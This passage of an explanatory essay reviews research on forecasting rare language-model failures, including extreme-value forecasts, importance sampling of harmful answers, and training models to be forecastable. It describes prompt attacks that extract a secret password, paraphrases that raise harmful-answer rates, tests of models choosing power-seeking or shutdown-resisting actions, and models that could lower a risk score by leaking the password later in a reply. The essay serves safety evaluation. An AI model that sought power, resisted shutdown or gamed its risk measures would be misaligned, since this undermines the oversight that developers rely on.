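More test data helped the Gumbel-tail method a lot but the lognormal method very little. With only 100 test queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the Gumbel-tail method had no advantage. Its errors did not grow steadily with deployment size, but the results for deployments of 50,000 and 90,000 queries are noisier because 100,000 queries yield only one deployment set of either size per topic.

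The Gumbel-tail method's average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the lognormal method. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Anthropic highlights a figure of 86% within a factor of ten, which applies to forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

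The method did better at forecasting how often queries would exceed a fixed probability, such as 0.5, when too few test queries had exceeded it to measure the frequency directly. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the lognormal method. The lognormal method did so badly here because a small error in a high quantile can become a large error in a frequency.

The probability of one specific answer is a poor measure of danger, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query and checked each for a key term. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst deployed query would match the worst test query. Part of the improvement comes from higher probabilities, which leave less room for large errors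 in orders of magnitude.

The researchers also tested whether models would choose undesirable actions, such as seeking power or resisting being shut down. They wrote about 100,000 sets of background instructions, each giving the model a role, and asked two-choice questions under each. The extreme value method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal method. The gap was smaller in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no test probability had exceeded 0.5. In those cases the extreme value method's error was 0.14 and the lognormal method's was 0.18. Answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

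Forecasts that are wrong by a factor of ten can still help with some decisions. Developers often use one model to generate attacks on another, and may have to choose between many attacks and fewer, better ones. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, only slightly more than the 54% from always making the most common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

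Only 34% of the forecasts for dangerous information were too low. Jones and colleagues compare this with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method, but a forecast of the correct return level would be too low 63% of the time, so the forecasts were more cautious than Jones and colleagues suggest. Schwarzer and Niekum trace a cause to the standard procedure, which treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as the level that one query in 1,001 exceeds. The highest score is rarer than that on average when rarity is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the fitted line tends to rise too steeply.

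Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to ten scores is sensitive to chance, that the test set may not reach the extreme tail, and that their forecasts lack uncertainty estimates. Their deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their test sets. They think that forecasting for billions of queries requires "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. This is optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line across six factors of ten, and the ten fitted scores span only one. Anthropic compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from readings near the surface. Many lakes have a layer in which the temperature drops abruptly, and forecasts of rare failures could go wrong in a similar way.

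### Measuring the risk of a single query

Any such forecast depends on the elicitation probabilities of the test queries, and small probabilities take a lot of computation to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ordinary testing misses, using 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

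The researchers reduce the computation needed with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated probability that the original gives a harmful answer is then 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.05%.

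These estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion, which is too small to verify with 10,000 direct samples. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters and a reliable way to judge which answers are harmful. The experiments used a second model as the judge, and such judges make mistakes.

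Slightly rewording a request can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues generated 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the models. For one request, the most dangerous paraphrase raised Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings of the same request are safe.

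To forecast the worst unseen query, they estimated F(t), the share of test queries with a probability of at most t, and calculated the chance that at least one of n new queries would exceed t:

1 − F(t)ⁿ

They used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases as test queries and the rest as the deployment, and the forecasts were close to what happened. But this is much easier than the task Jones and colleagues attempted, because the deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and a random split puts paraphrases of nearly every request in both sets.

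This forecast uses the observed distribution rather than an extreme value limit, so it cannot extrapolate beyond the largest test value. The forecast chance that some deployed query will exceed t is about 90% if one test query does, and zero if none does. The improved estimates for single queries are likely to be more useful as inputs to a method that extrapolates, as Angell and colleagues suggest.

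### Training a model to be forecastable

Extrapolating a straight line from the highest test scores can also fail when deployment includes a dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such failures in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, forecasts for each of the eleven models were typically too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the highest actual probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

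No forecasting method can account for a kind of query that is missing from its data, so one proposal is to change the language model instead. Training repeatedly splits a large set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecasts the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error.

In their main language experiment, a small model held a password that it was supposed to keep secret. Most prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract it, but 0.32% were much stronger attacks that the test sets usually missed. Their training method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model only to lower its risk. Both approaches reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

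The reduction in risk came from a restriction that Schwarzer and Niekum added to their main method, which ignores any adjustment that would raise a query's score. They added it because a forecast that is too low can become accurate if the model becomes either safer on the worst queries or more dangerous on the ordinary ones. In a run without the restriction, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Even with the restriction, an adjustment for one query can still affect others.

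A model's failures can be forecast accurately even if the model is unsafe. For example, if a model revealed the password with probability 0.9 in response to every prompt, its failure rate would be perfectly predictable. A forecast estimates how large the risk is, but the developer must still decide whether that risk is acceptable.

A model can also become predictable because it has stopped working. In early training runs on the toxic prompts, forecasts improved at all four model sizes, but the trained models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method. A version that limits how much the model can change reduced the squared error on those prompts by a factor of 3.2 and left normal replies almost intact.

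Training against a risk score can make the score misleading. Here the score covered only the first word or part-word of a reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version leaked it in none. Such checks matter more when developers have trained a model to do well on the forecast.

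### How well the theory fits

Forecasting language model failures avoids two of the problems that make pandemic deaths hard to forecast. An elicitation probability lies between 0 and 1, so its mean exists and a sample average converges at the usual rate. Cirillo's objection to forecasting the mean therefore does not apply to the number of failures per million queries. Developers can also generate enough data to estimate a tail, and can test forecasts on held-out queries. They could use far more than ten scores, provided the larger set still follows a straight line.

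The assumption that test and deployed queries come from the same distribution is much harder to justify. Users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their queries when it refuses. When someone publishes an effective attack, thousands of people may repeat it, so dangerous queries also arrive in clusters. Jones and colleagues did not study these changes.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can look almost identical by standard statistical measures while their worst cases differ by any chosen amount. Making about two queries in a deployment far more dangerous than the rest is enough to produce this difference. They also tested a milder shift by drawing the test prompts only from the weakest family of attacks. This raised the squared error of the untrained model's forecast from 3.1 to 13.8. Training still reduced the error by a factor of about 59, but only because the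 training data included samples of the stronger attacks.

Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, using the queries that people send. These updates would catch gradual changes in use and could warn a developer that the highest probabilities are rising. They would give little warning of a new attack that works the first time someone tries it.

All these methods forecast how often a model fails, or how likely it is to fail on its worst query, but not how much harm a failure causes. Most people who receive dangerous instructions may do nothing with them, while one may cause a disaster. The harm per failure could therefore have a fat tail even though the probability of failure is bounded.
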